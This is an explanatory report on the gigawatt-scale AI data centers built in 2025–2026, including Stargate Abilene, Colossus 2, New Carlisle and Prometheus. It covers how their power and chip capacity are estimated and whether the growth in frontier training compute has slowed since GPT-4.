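# Gigawatt-scale AI clusters of 2025–2026 and the training runs they make possible

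## Training compute and the question of whether its growth slowed after GPT-4

In 2025 and 2026, several companies built AI computing sites that each draw about a gigawatt of electricity, enough for roughly a million American homes. The best known are Stargate Abilene in Texas, which OpenAI uses; SpaceXAI's (formerly xAI's) Colossus 2 in Memphis; New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic under the name Project Rainier; Meta's Prometheus in Ohio; and Microsoft's Fairwater. Companies use them to run existing models for customers and to train new ones.

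For more than a decade, the compute used in the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold each year. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, many people thought this growth had slowed, partly because companies lacked the chips to sustain it. The gigawatt sites hold far more chips than earlier sites, so there is reason to expect the growth to resume. That depends partly on whether the added chips are enough to sustain the earlier rate, and partly on how companies choose to use them.

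### What training compute counts

A language model such as GPT-4 consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Its unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), which is one addition or multiplication. FLOP/s is a measure of speed, in operations per second. The totals are so large that people give them as powers of ten, and a run of 10^26 FLOP uses ten times as much compute as a run of 10^25 FLOP.

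Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, and its loss, the average error on text it has not seen, falls. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model then attempts tasks, and rewards for good attempts make similar ones more likely. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), writing as Anthropic's chief science officer, mentions science problems, code and being "helpful, honest, and harmless" among the things models learn at this stage.

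For pretraining there is a simple rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Tokens are the words or parts of words into which a program splits text before the model processes it. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to change the parameter afterwards takes about four more. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (1.75×10^11) × (3×10^11) = 3.15×10^23 FLOP, which agrees with the 3×10^23 listed by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute with a large public database of AI models.

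Many newer models send each token through only part of the network, and only the parameters in that part, called active parameters, are used in the computation. A model with a trillion parameters, a tenth of them active, takes about as much compute per token as an ordinary model with 100 billion. RL has no equally simple rule, because the model has to generate attempts before it can learn from them, and the compute needed depends on how many there are and how long they run.

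OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training compute. Epoch AI estimates it at 2.1×10^25 FLOP, based on the hardware and the length of the run. Transformer's autumn 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that leaked data examined by the research firm SemiAnalysis suggest about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips ran for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can do at most 3.12×10^14 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common at the time, so the whole cluster could have done about 6×10^25 over the run. Real runs achieve only a fraction of the peak, and if this one achieved a third, the total would be about 2×10^25, close to Epoch's estimate.

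For many other models, nobody outside the company knows even that much. Epoch AI then estimates compute from benchmark scores, using the relation between the two in models whose compute is known. When it tested the method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is about six months' growth at the trend rate of four to five times a year. A single estimate therefore can't show whether a model is on the trend or half a year behind it, though it can show a gap of several years.

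### The trend of four to five times a year

The usual source for the trend is a 2024 study by Sevilla and Roldán at Epoch AI, which covers models from 2010 to May 2024 and summarizes the growth in training compute as four to five times a year. Across all "notable" models, meaning those with many citations, record results, wide use or historical importance, compute grew 4.1 times a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3.7 to 4.6. For frontier models, defined as those among the ten largest by training compute when released, it grew 5.3 times a year over the whole period, but growth slowed around 2018, to 4.2 times a year (3.6 to 4.9). For the ten largest language models, it grew 5.0 times a year (3.1 to 7.3) from about the time of GPT-3 onwards.

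Some of these numbers depend on judgment calls. The estimate of 4.2 times a year for frontier models excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems from DeepMind that used enormous amounts of compute for their time, mostly on simulated games. Including them lowers the growth rate after 2018 to 3.3 times a year. There is a reasonable case for excluding them, since they resemble nothing else in the data, but the lower end of the trend is less certain than the interval suggests.

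As a check, they extended the trend forward from GPT-3. If compute grew fourfold each year, the largest training run would have reached 1×10^25 FLOP by GPT-4's release and 4×10^25 by December 2023, when Google released Gemini Ultra. If it grew fivefold, the figures would have been 3×10^25 and 8×10^25. They estimated that GPT-4 used 2×10^25 FLOP and Gemini Ultra 5×10^25, both within the projected ranges.

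Bigger clusters of chips account for most of the growth in training compute, and longer runs account for the rest. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the performance of the leading company-owned clusters grew about 3.0 times a year between 2019 and 2025, while the largest runs became 1.4 times longer each year. Together, these rates imply that training compute grew about 4.2 times a year.

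The training compute of frontier language models has grown by a factor of five a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to the latest published estimate, in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* as updated on 5 November 2026. An Epoch AI summary page gives a 90 percent interval of four to six. This estimate doesn't show whether growth slowed after 2023, because it is a single average rate for the whole period and faster growth in the earlier years could mask a later slowdown.

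Another way to look for a slowdown is to calculate how large the biggest training run should have been at each date after GPT-4. The figures below use simple multiplication, starting from 2×10^25 FLOP in March 2023.

| Date | At 4 times a year (FLOP) | At 5 times a year (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 (GPT-4) | 2×10^25 | 2×10^25 |
| December 2023 | 5.7×10^25 | 6.7×10^25 |
| December 2024 | 2.3×10^26 | 3.3×10^26 |
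| December 2025 | 9.1×10^26 | 1.7×10^27 |
| December 2026 | 3.6×10^27 | 8.4×10^27 |
| December 2027 | 1.4×10^28 | 4.2×10^28 |

The two columns start at the same value but differ by a factor of nearly three by the end of 2027, so a fairly wide range of values could count as "back on the trend."

### Why people thought growth had slowed

As far as anyone outside the companies could tell, the largest models at the end of 2024 were far below the 2×10^26 FLOP or more expected by then. Of the 2023 and 2024 models for which Epoch AI gives a training compute figure, none exceeds Gemini Ultra's 5×10^25 FLOP. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used 3.8×10^25 FLOP, less than twice as much as GPT-4, which came out sixteen months earlier. The Llama figure is solid because Meta published the parameter and token counts. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4o is the same but much less certain.

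In late 2024, news outlets ran headlines saying scaling was dead, because companies were reportedly gaining too little from larger pretraining runs. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its attempt at a much larger pretrained model, in February 2025. The publication Transformer described it as "widely seen as disappointing". Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI itself had thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

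GPT-4.5's training compute is uncertain. Epoch AI lists it at 6.4×10^25 FLOP, about three times GPT-4's, and marks the figure as low-precision. Yet in explaining its guess for another model, Epoch groups GPT-4.5 with xAI's Grok-3 as "next-generation", and it lists Grok-3 at 4.6×10^26 FLOP, seven times its figure for GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 would be on the growth trend if it used about as much compute as Grok-3, but only a modest step up from GPT-4 if the lower figure is right.

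GPT-5, released in August 2025, looked like the clearest evidence of a slowdown. OpenAI had historically raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT, which would have put GPT-5 above 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that it very likely used less than even its predecessor. This is an inference, since OpenAI has not confirmed the training compute of either model. The same reasoning led Epoch to expect the dip to be temporary.

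Until about September 2024, most language models used a hundred times more compute in pretraining than in post-training, which covers all the training that follows. Researchers then developed the methods behind "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering, and these methods made post-training far more productive. Epoch roughly estimates that a developer using them could cut pretraining compute about tenfold and still get the same performance. In Epoch's example, a company that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could use the new methods to get an equally good model with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training.

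That explains how OpenAI could use less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 and get an even better model. Epoch AI attributes this to a lack of time. The methods needed a great deal of experimentation, which is slower and more expensive on a large model, and training data that takes a while to design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic was ahead in coding, and customers had been waiting since 2023 for a model called GPT-5. So OpenAI took a smaller model and pushed the second stage of training as far as it could.

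This way of saving compute works only for a limited time. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If post-training started at one hundredth of pretraining compute, two such increases would make the two stages equal. Any further tenfold increase would make the whole run much larger, so the approach would no longer save compute compared with scaling pretraining. Epoch AI noted that training compute might not return to growth if good pretraining text or good RL tasks ran short.

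"Training compute" here means the compute used in the final run only. Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A company can use far more compute every year while its largest run stays the same size. It is also unclear whether a smaller model's total should include the compute of a larger model that wrote its training data. If it should, some of the apparent slowdown results from how compute is counted.

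The other qualification is that the largest models and the best models are different groups. The trend describes the largest models, regardless of quality, and their growth may hardly have slowed. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is the largest known run listed by Epoch AI, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, almost exactly where growth of four times a year from GPT-4 would put it. Growth clearly slowed among the best models. Epoch AI notes that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. Anthropic says that most of its 2026 models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning, in a statement discussed in *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong (backslashN, 2026), though a reply there points out that the largest may have used more.

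### The argument from the new sites

People who expected large runs to come back mostly pointed to the shortage of chips. Josh You estimated for Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 of them, probably more. That would have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when it also needed them to serve customers and run experiments. Rohan Pandey, a former OpenAI researcher, similarly argued that projects on the scale of Stargate and Colossus 2, which could support a hundred times GPT-4's compute, take time to build, so people should "let the labs cook". A hundred times GPT-4's compute is 2×10^27 FLOP, which the trend reaches during 2026.

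Some historical evidence supports the idea that training runs grow when clusters do. Pilz and colleagues estimated the computing speed that each of the largest runs would have needed, assuming that the chips achieved 40 percent of their peak, and compared it with the speed of the largest company clusters of the time. From 2019 to 2025, the two grew at statistically indistinguishable rates. The clusters were consistently about ten times faster than the runs required, so the largest run never needed close to the full capacity of the largest cluster. If that relation holds, much bigger clusters should bring much bigger runs.

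Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The sites deliver the claimed capacity on time. Announcements describe finished campuses, and a training run can use only the chips that are installed, powered and working when it starts.
2. That capacity, over a run of normal length, reaches the trend. Waiting longer is only a limited substitute for more chips, since better chips and methods arrive in the meantime; Epoch AI puts the point where further length stops paying at around nine months.
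3. One run can use it. The chips in a run have to keep exchanging results, and this gets harder as their number grows or when they are in different places.
4. A company will give it to one run. Customers and researchers want the same chips, and You called committing half of them to a single run "pretty irresponsible".

The largest training runs are projected to return to growth of four to five times a year. Counting from GPT-4, that rate implies a run of roughly 4×10^27 to 8×10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026, and about four or five times that a year later. One such run would set a record but not quite restore the trend, which is measured across the five or ten largest models. Restoring it would require several companies to train at this scale.

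## What counts as a gigawatt site and how its size is estimated

People use "one gigawatt" for several quantities, and the choice can shift the date a site "reaches a gigawatt" by two years. Facility power is the electrical capacity of a whole site, including cooling, lighting and losses. IT power is the part available to the computing hardware, so it limits how many chips can run. Facility power is typically 1.2 to 1.4 times IT power, so a site with a gigawatt of facility power has about 710 to 830 megawatts (MW) for computing.

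Epoch AI estimates that a site's average power consumption is 60 to 80 percent of its capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. Planned capacity is what a site should have once complete, and companies can announce it before they build anything.

The date Amazon's New Carlisle site passed a gigawatt depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates its IT power at 910 MW in March 2026. With the ratio of 1.2 that Epoch normally uses for Amazon, that is about 1,090 MW of facility power, so the site passed a gigawatt of facility power in March. Its IT power passed a gigawatt in October, at 1,037 MW. Its average draw has probably not passed a gigawatt yet, since 80 percent of its October facility power is just under 1,000 MW and the next expansion is not due until March 2028. Planned capacity is 1,925 MW of IT power, or about 2.3 GW of facility power.

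Companies don't report these quantities consistently. The developer Vantage says its Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas, has 1.4 GW of IT power, while Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) lists the site's estimated facility power as 2 GW. SpaceX's stock-market filing gives "compute power" for Colossus 2, which Epoch takes to mean server power alone, about an eighth less than IT power.

Planned capacity is the least reliable guide to what a training run could use. Uptime Institute, which studies and certifies data centers, expects half of the proposed sites above 100 MW to go ahead, and half of those to reach their projected capacity. Its *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) therefore concludes that about a quarter of the planned power will be in active use. That may be too low, because it leaves out the power used by sites that open but fall short of their projected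 capacity. The estimate also covers proposals of all kinds, whereas Epoch includes a planned site only once construction has started and completion looks reasonably likely.

Claims about finished capacity also need checking. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that when Musk announced the site had reached a gigawatt, satellite images showed only about 350 MW of cooling.

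### How Epoch AI estimates a site

Most public figures for these sites come from Epoch AI's database, which covered 99 sites by late November 2026. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers derive these figures.

Epoch's researchers first find the sites using news stories, company announcements, social media and other databases. Often they know only the county and have to search satellite images for the buildings. They distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse by its large cooling units outside or on the roof, rows of backup generators, and electrical substation. For example, The New York Times alerted Epoch to Amazon sites in Mississippi, and the researchers found one in Madison County because its buildings looked like Amazon's in Indiana.

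Next they count the cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, so the amount of cooling reveals roughly how much computing hardware a building can support. Using the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, Epoch fitted a model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its size, and the number and diameter of its fans. The rest is simple:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

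facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of facility power to IT power, and Epoch assumes 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others unless it has better evidence. At a Google building in Omaha, the researchers saw seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, and the model's estimate was 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

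Permits also give the number of backup generators or gas turbines, and sometimes include blueprints. They are especially useful for learning what is planned, which satellite images don't show, although plans change.

If Epoch knows how many chips a site has, it can skip the cooling and multiply:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The factor of 1.14 covers IT equipment outside the AI servers. SpaceX's filing lists about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors and 210 MW of server power for the first part of Colossus 2. Multiplying that power by 1.14 gives 239 MW of IT power. Epoch trusts this method more, but companies seldom publish the necessary numbers.

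Estimating when a site opens involves more guesswork. Epoch AI assumes by default that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, or later if the cooling or power equipment isn't in place. Cars in the parking lot, executives' remarks and infrared drone video sometimes give a better date.

### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site estimated at 1,000 MW probably has between roughly 700 and 1,400 MW. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* placed New Carlisle first in early November, at 1,037 MW, and Colossus 2 second, at 946 MW. That ten percent difference is too small to show which was larger. By the end of the month Epoch had raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW, but that lead is also within the margin of error.

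The cooling model could be off by a factor of two in either direction, because the same equipment can run at different settings. Where Epoch had another figure to compare with, the model's estimate was between 77 and 118 percent of it. Epoch had adjusted the model using those same comparisons, so they are weaker evidence of its accuracy.

The worst known error came from misidentifying equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, and the model produced an estimate of 1.5 GW, which they recognized as impossible for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no visible cooling equipment to count, so at New Carlisle Epoch relies on permits, the state of the buildings, and statements such as one from October 2025, when the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 of the company's Trainium2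 chips were running in Indiana.

Size estimates are more reliable for well-documented sites. For Stargate Abilene, Epoch has six sources for the power capacity, ranging from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and it settled on 147 MW. Even at 139 MW, the eight buildings would total 1.1 GW, so Abilene counts as a gigawatt site when complete.

### What an H100-equivalent is

Power doesn't tell you how much arithmetic a site can do, because some chips do more with each watt. Epoch therefore also expresses a site's capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a model from 2022) that would match it. The conversion uses each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which Epoch believes most frontier training runs use:

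H100-equivalents = site's total peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ (1.979×10^15)

The final number is the H100's peak. Nvidia's data sheet lists twice that, but the higher figure applies only when the chip can skip a fixed share of zeros in the data, which training runs generally don't do. A GB200 processor in Colossus 2 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents. The ratios between chips would be different for 16-bit or 4-bit arithmetic, and the measure doesn't account for memory or the network between chips.

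The two measures of size can rank sites differently. New Carlisle has more IT power than Abilene (1,037 MW against 824 MW) but fewer H100-equivalents (818,000 against 1,019,000), because Abilene's Nvidia chips do over 50 percent more 8-bit arithmetic per megawatt. The H100-equivalent figures are also less certain, because Epoch often doesn't know which chips are in a building and infers them from what the owner was buying one quarter earlier.

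### How fast the largest sites are growing

In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of about 3.3x per year. In September, it found that the record for IT power had doubled every ten months, or about 2.3x per year.

Computing capacity grows faster than power because chips are improving. If capacity grows 3.3 times a year and power grows 2.3 times, capacity per watt must grow about 1.4 times. The figures for Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 fit this well. Colossus 1 had about 720 H100-equivalents per megawatt in February 2025, and Colossus 2 had about 1,175 in June 2026, an increase of 1.4 times a year. New Carlisle, which held the power record between them, had about 750 per megawatt, so the gain depends a lot on whose chips a company uses.

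Neither rate is precise. The rate for computing capacity is based on ten records and the rate for power on only six, two of which New Carlisle set when it already held the record. When Epoch simulated errors in the underlying estimates, the growth in computing capacity ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year and the growth in power from 1.5 to 2.9. Two of the ten computing records belonged to Meta's Prometheus, but Epoch has since lowered its estimates for that site, and under the new ones it never held the record. Leaving those two out and adding Colossus 2's June expansion raises the fitted growth in computing capacity to about 3.7 times a year.

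Growth of 3.3 times a year is slower than the trend in training compute, which is four to five times a year. If runs kept getting 1.4 times longer each year, the rate Pilz and colleagues found, that would make up the difference, since 3.3 × 1.4 is about 4.6. Once runs stop getting longer, those that use a fixed share of the largest site would fall behind the trend unless they got more computation out of each chip.

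### How Epoch's November 2025 forecast turned out

When Epoch AI launched the database on 4 November 2025, it forecast that five sites would likely pass a gigawatt of facility power between January and July 2026. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) lists the forecast month for each site, so readers can check the predictions.

Epoch's later records mostly give IT power, which must be converted for the comparison. The table uses a factor of 1.2 for New Carlisle, 147 MW per building for Abilene, and factors of both 1.2 and 1.4 for the other sites. The IT power figures come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, *Meta Prometheus* and *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, and from the New Carlisle record.

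| Site | Forecast to pass 1 GW | Facility power in that month | Passed 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | 0.75 GW | March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 0.3 GW | June 2026 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 ("borderline") | 0.4 GW | No; 0.8–0.9 GW, with no more projected |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | 0.4–0.5 GW | Not by the end of November, at 0.8–0.9 GW |
| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | 0.6 GW | About November 2026 |

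Two of the five sites passed a gigawatt by the end of July, and a third probably did in November. Every forecast date was too early. For these three sites, the delay was two to four months, which is within the six-month margin that Epoch now gives for most of its dates. The forecast clearly missed on Prometheus, which is now scheduled to pass a gigawatt between January and July 2027, depending on the ratio. Comparing the forecast with IT power would make it seem less accurate than it was, because only New Carlisle and Colossus 2 have passed a gigawatt by that measure.

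Some of these misses came from Epoch's counting rather than slow construction. In January 2026 it still expected Prometheus to exceed 1,360 MW by the end of the year, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). In April it removed six buildings that it had wrongly taken to hold AI chips. The same month, Epoch reported that four of Abilene's eight buildings were operating. Five days later it cut that to two, because Oracle, which owns the chips there, had posted that only 200 MW was running. Epoch's figure for current capacity had been double the correct one, even though Abilene is one of the best-documented sites. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records both corrections, as well as a delay of Abilene's last two buildings from July to November.

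This mainly tests the dates, because the outcomes are Epoch's own later estimates. Company statements support some of those estimates. Oracle told investors in September 2026 that it had delivered six of Abilene's eight buildings, totaling 618 MW, which exactly matches Epoch's figure of 103 MW of IT power per building. Oracle gave no date for the other two, and Epoch's November estimate assumes they took as long to finish as an earlier building.

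The forecast was closer on the size of the year's largest site. Epoch expected Colossus 2 to have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and Epoch's late-November estimate was 1.475 million. But opening dates matter for the trend. If the compute used in the largest training run grows four to five times a year, it grows 1.6 to 1.7 times in four months, so the first big run at a site that opens four months late must use 1.6 to 1.7 times as much compute to be on the trend.

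## The Nvidia-based sites: Stargate Abilene, Colossus 2, Prometheus and Fairwater

Four of the five sites in Epoch's forecast use Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which succeeded the H100 generation. At the fifth, New Carlisle, Amazon uses its own chips. Blackwell chips come in two main versions, the B200 and the newer B300, which Nvidia calls GB200 and GB300 when it mounts them beside a general-purpose processor. Each Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so a million H100-equivalents is about 400,000 chips.

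The table lists Epoch AI's estimates of each site's capacity in H100-equivalents, with IT power in parentheses.

| Site | Chip owner | Users | End of 2025 | End of June 2026 | End of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 255,000 (206 MW) | 509,000 (412 MW) | 1,019,000 (824 MW), a quarter of it unconfirmed |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 278,000 (239 MW) | 1,112,000 (946 MW) | 1,475,000 (1,246 MW) |
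| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 87,000 (76 MW) | 419,000 (368 MW) | 770,000 (676 MW), partly a projection |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | Probably OpenAI and Microsoft | 388,000 (321 MW) | 769,000 (636 MW) | 769,000 (636 MW) |

Together, the four sites grew from about 1.0 million H100-equivalents to 4.0 million in eleven months. The real growth may have been closer to threefold, because Prometheus's first big expansion appears in a satellite image from 18 January 2026 and some of it may already have been running in December. Even threefold growth is fast, but it doesn't mean training runs grew at the same rate. Several competing companies use the chips, and these sites are well known because they were expanding quickly, so they may not be typical.

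### Stargate Abilene

Stargate is a $500 billion program to build data centers for OpenAI, with Oracle and the investment company SoftBank as partners. Abilene is the first of its seven American sites, and in April 2026 it was the only one operating. Crusoe, which builds AI data centers, started clearing land there in the second quarter of 2024.

Stargate Abilene has eight buildings of the same capacity. Each holds about 50,000 Blackwell chips, needs 103 MW of IT power and cost about $3.9 billion, chips included, by Epoch AI's estimate. The site's capacity at any date therefore depends almost entirely on how many buildings are open, which makes it easy to track.

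Oracle began delivering GB200s in June 2025, and Crusoe announced on 30 September that the two-building first phase was live. Epoch AI counts only one of those buildings from that date. Trucks and construction equipment still surrounded the other, so Epoch dates it to late December. Buildings 3 and 4 followed in May 2026, and Oracle confirmed in September that it had delivered six buildings in all. That brought the site to 764,000 H100-equivalents, the latest figure supported by a company statement.

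The figure of 1,019,000 adds Buildings 7 and 8, which Epoch AI estimates opened around 1 November. In March, Building 8 looked about as far along as Building 3 had the previous September, and the estimate assumes that Building 3 opened seven months after that. But Epoch has since moved Building 3's opening from April to late May, so the gap was eight months. By the same reasoning, Building 8 would have opened in the second half of November. The site has probably reached a million H100-equivalents, but perhaps only just.

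Most of the chips are B300s. Epoch AI's change log, *AI data centers updates*, puts their number at 302,400 as of November, enough for six buildings. The first two buildings hold about 100,000 older GB200s.

Abilene gets its electricity from the grid, which includes local wind power, and from a gas plant on the site. A 200 MW substation was enough for the first two buildings, but the rest needed a new 1 GW substation, which looked complete by late July 2026. On-site gas plants let developers avoid long waits for a grid connection, although they raise the cost.

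Epoch AI expects Abilene to host OpenAI's largest computing cluster. In April 2026, it reported that OpenAI had planned to expand the site to 2.1 GW of facility power but decided to put that capacity elsewhere. Microsoft has taken the adjacent 900 MW site instead, where the first chips are projected for late 2027.

### Colossus 1 and 2

SpaceXAI built its Memphis sites unusually quickly. In 2024 xAI, which has since become part of SpaceX, took over a closed Electrolux appliance factory and filled it with 100,000 H100s in 122 days, according to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called this "superhuman". Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* reports a similar pace, with work beginning on 24 April and 100,000 H100-equivalents running by 2 September.

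xAI doubled Colossus 1 to 200,000 chips by February 2025 and added 30,000 GB200s in July, bringing the site to 276,000 H100-equivalents and 340 MW. It has stayed at that level except for a temporary drop that autumn, while xAI was replacing the cooling equipment. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to lease the entire site, leaving SpaceXAI no room to train its own models there.

Work on Colossus 2 began in February 2025, next to an existing building. SpaceX described three batches of chips in its stock-market filing, and Epoch AI matched them to satellite images:

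- about 110,000 GB200s, running by October 2025;
- 110,000 GB300s, running by April 2026;
- at least 220,000 more GB300s, running by June 2026.

At Colossus 2, xAI had its first batch of chips running less than eight months after land clearing began. The first 50,000 chips at Abilene took sixteen months. The comparison somewhat favors xAI, which didn't have to construct its first building, but its later batches also came quickly.

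The June total of 946 MW is the filing's power figures multiplied by Epoch's usual allowance for other equipment. The cooling visible at the time could support about 850 MW, and the power supply about 900 MW. Both figures are slightly below the total, but close enough to suggest that SpaceX had installed the chips it described.

#### Turbines and batteries

Much of xAI's speed came from not waiting for a grid connection. It put gas turbines, many of them mobile, just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Epoch AI suggests xAI may have done so because it expected faster approval there. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter*, from September 2025, reported that the supplier Solaris expected to have over 1.1 GW of turbines running for xAI by the second quarter of 2027. Colossus 2 alone had enough power for about 900 MW of computing hardware by June 2026, so the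 supply seems to have grown much faster than that schedule.

The turbines are also a legal risk. In April 2026 the civil rights organization NAACP and two environmental law groups sued xAI, alleging that it was running them without permits. The plaintiffs believed there were 33 turbines, but Mississippi's environmental regulator then confirmed 46, and Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. When the NAACP asked for an emergency order to shut them down, xAI replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them. A court order against the turbines could therefore have stopped a training run.

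Batteries help cover sudden changes in demand, which turbines are slow to follow. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, reported that SpaceX was installing 5.9 gigawatt-hours of batteries at Colossus 2, with more to come. Fully charged, these could run the whole site at its late-November size for three or four hours.

#### Why the estimate rose by 300 MW in November

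Epoch AI raised its figure for Colossus 2 from 946 to 1,246 MW during November. It gave no reason, but the likely one is that part of a third building opened earlier than expected.

In August, Epoch AI projected that this building would open in February 2027 and add 585 MW and 712,000 H100-equivalents. The November increase was 300 MW and 363,000 H100-equivalents, 51 percent of the projected addition on both measures. A correction to the estimates for the older buildings would be unlikely to match so closely. The timing also fits, since the roof was half finished in mid-June and Knuhtsen and colleagues wrote on 3 November that a new Colossus 2 building called "MiniHard", apparently the same one, had taken only about five months to build.

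The new chips may have been running before Epoch counted them. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026) reports that SpaceX put its total "nameplate compute capacity" at 1.4 GW on 30 June and 1.7 GW on 30 September, also an increase of 0.3 GW. The figures cover the whole company, and nameplate capacity may include hardware that isn't fully in use, so this is weaker evidence than the match with the third building.

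In August, SpaceX expected to exceed 2 GW by the end of the year, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors* (2026). In October, its chief financial officer raised that projection to between 2.5 and 3 GW. Epoch's late-November estimates for Colossus 1 and 2 add up to about 1.6 GW of IT power. SpaceX and Epoch don't measure capacity identically, but their figures were only about 0.1 GW apart in June, so SpaceX would have to add much more capacity in December to meet its projection.

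The same is true of its plans for chips. Morales (2026) reported in September, in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*, that the company wanted to reach about 1.44 million GPUs and was building a 1.2 GW power plant to run them. The increase Epoch recorded in November corresponds to only about 145,000 Blackwell chips.

#### What SpaceXAI uses Colossus 2 for

In its stock-market listing filing, made public in May 2026, SpaceX said it was "the first company to deploy a coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster". "Coherent" here means that the chips can work together as one system. At the time, Colossus 2 had about 490 MW of IT power by Epoch's estimate, or 0.6 to 0.7 GW of facility power. Adding Colossus 1 brings total facility power to 1.0 to 1.2 GW. The claim therefore seems to require counting both sites as one cluster and measuring facility power rather than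 IT power.

In another passage, which Willison (2026) quotes, SpaceX wrote that Grok 5 was "currently being trained at COLOSSUS II", though companies seldom name the site of a training run. The same passage describes renting capacity at both sites to Anthropic. Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools that SpaceX has acquired, also uses Colossus 2. *SpaceX Rented Out Colossus 1 Over Its ‘Mish-Mash’ Of GPUs* (Saleem) reports that the AI developer Reflection began renting GB300s at Colossus 2 in July. So the site's 1.475 million H100-equivalents are an upper limit on what SpaceXAI could give one of its own runs there, and the amount available is probably well below that.

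### Meta's Prometheus

Prometheus stretches the full length of a business park in New Albany, Ohio. Some of its buildings are conventional data centers, some belong to the developers QTS and Vantage, and many are weatherproof tents. Meta owns the chips and is the only listed user. Epoch AI dates the first land clearing to April 2022, but most of the expansion came much later. Work on the northern area, where Meta has put up rows of tents, began around June 2025.

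Meta's tents are quick to build. One in the northern area had a complete roof by October 2025, about four months after land clearing began, and four more had roofs by January 2026. But Meta then lost the months it had saved on construction because it had to wait for electricity. At the end of August 2026, none of the northern tents was running AI chips because Socrates North, the gas plant meant to power them, wasn't operating.

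The southern tents had their own power plant, Socrates South, and some were already running. On 31 August RAAD, which films such sites by drone, took infrared video there. Epoch AI saw that the roof vents of four of the six tents (67 percent) were hot and that about 139 MW of the plant's 200 MW of turbines (69 percent) were operating. Because these two shares agree closely, the August estimate of 471 MW and 536,000 H100-equivalents is fairly convincing about which buildings were on. It is less convincing about the hardware inside, which Epoch infers to be B300s, partly from which chips were available.

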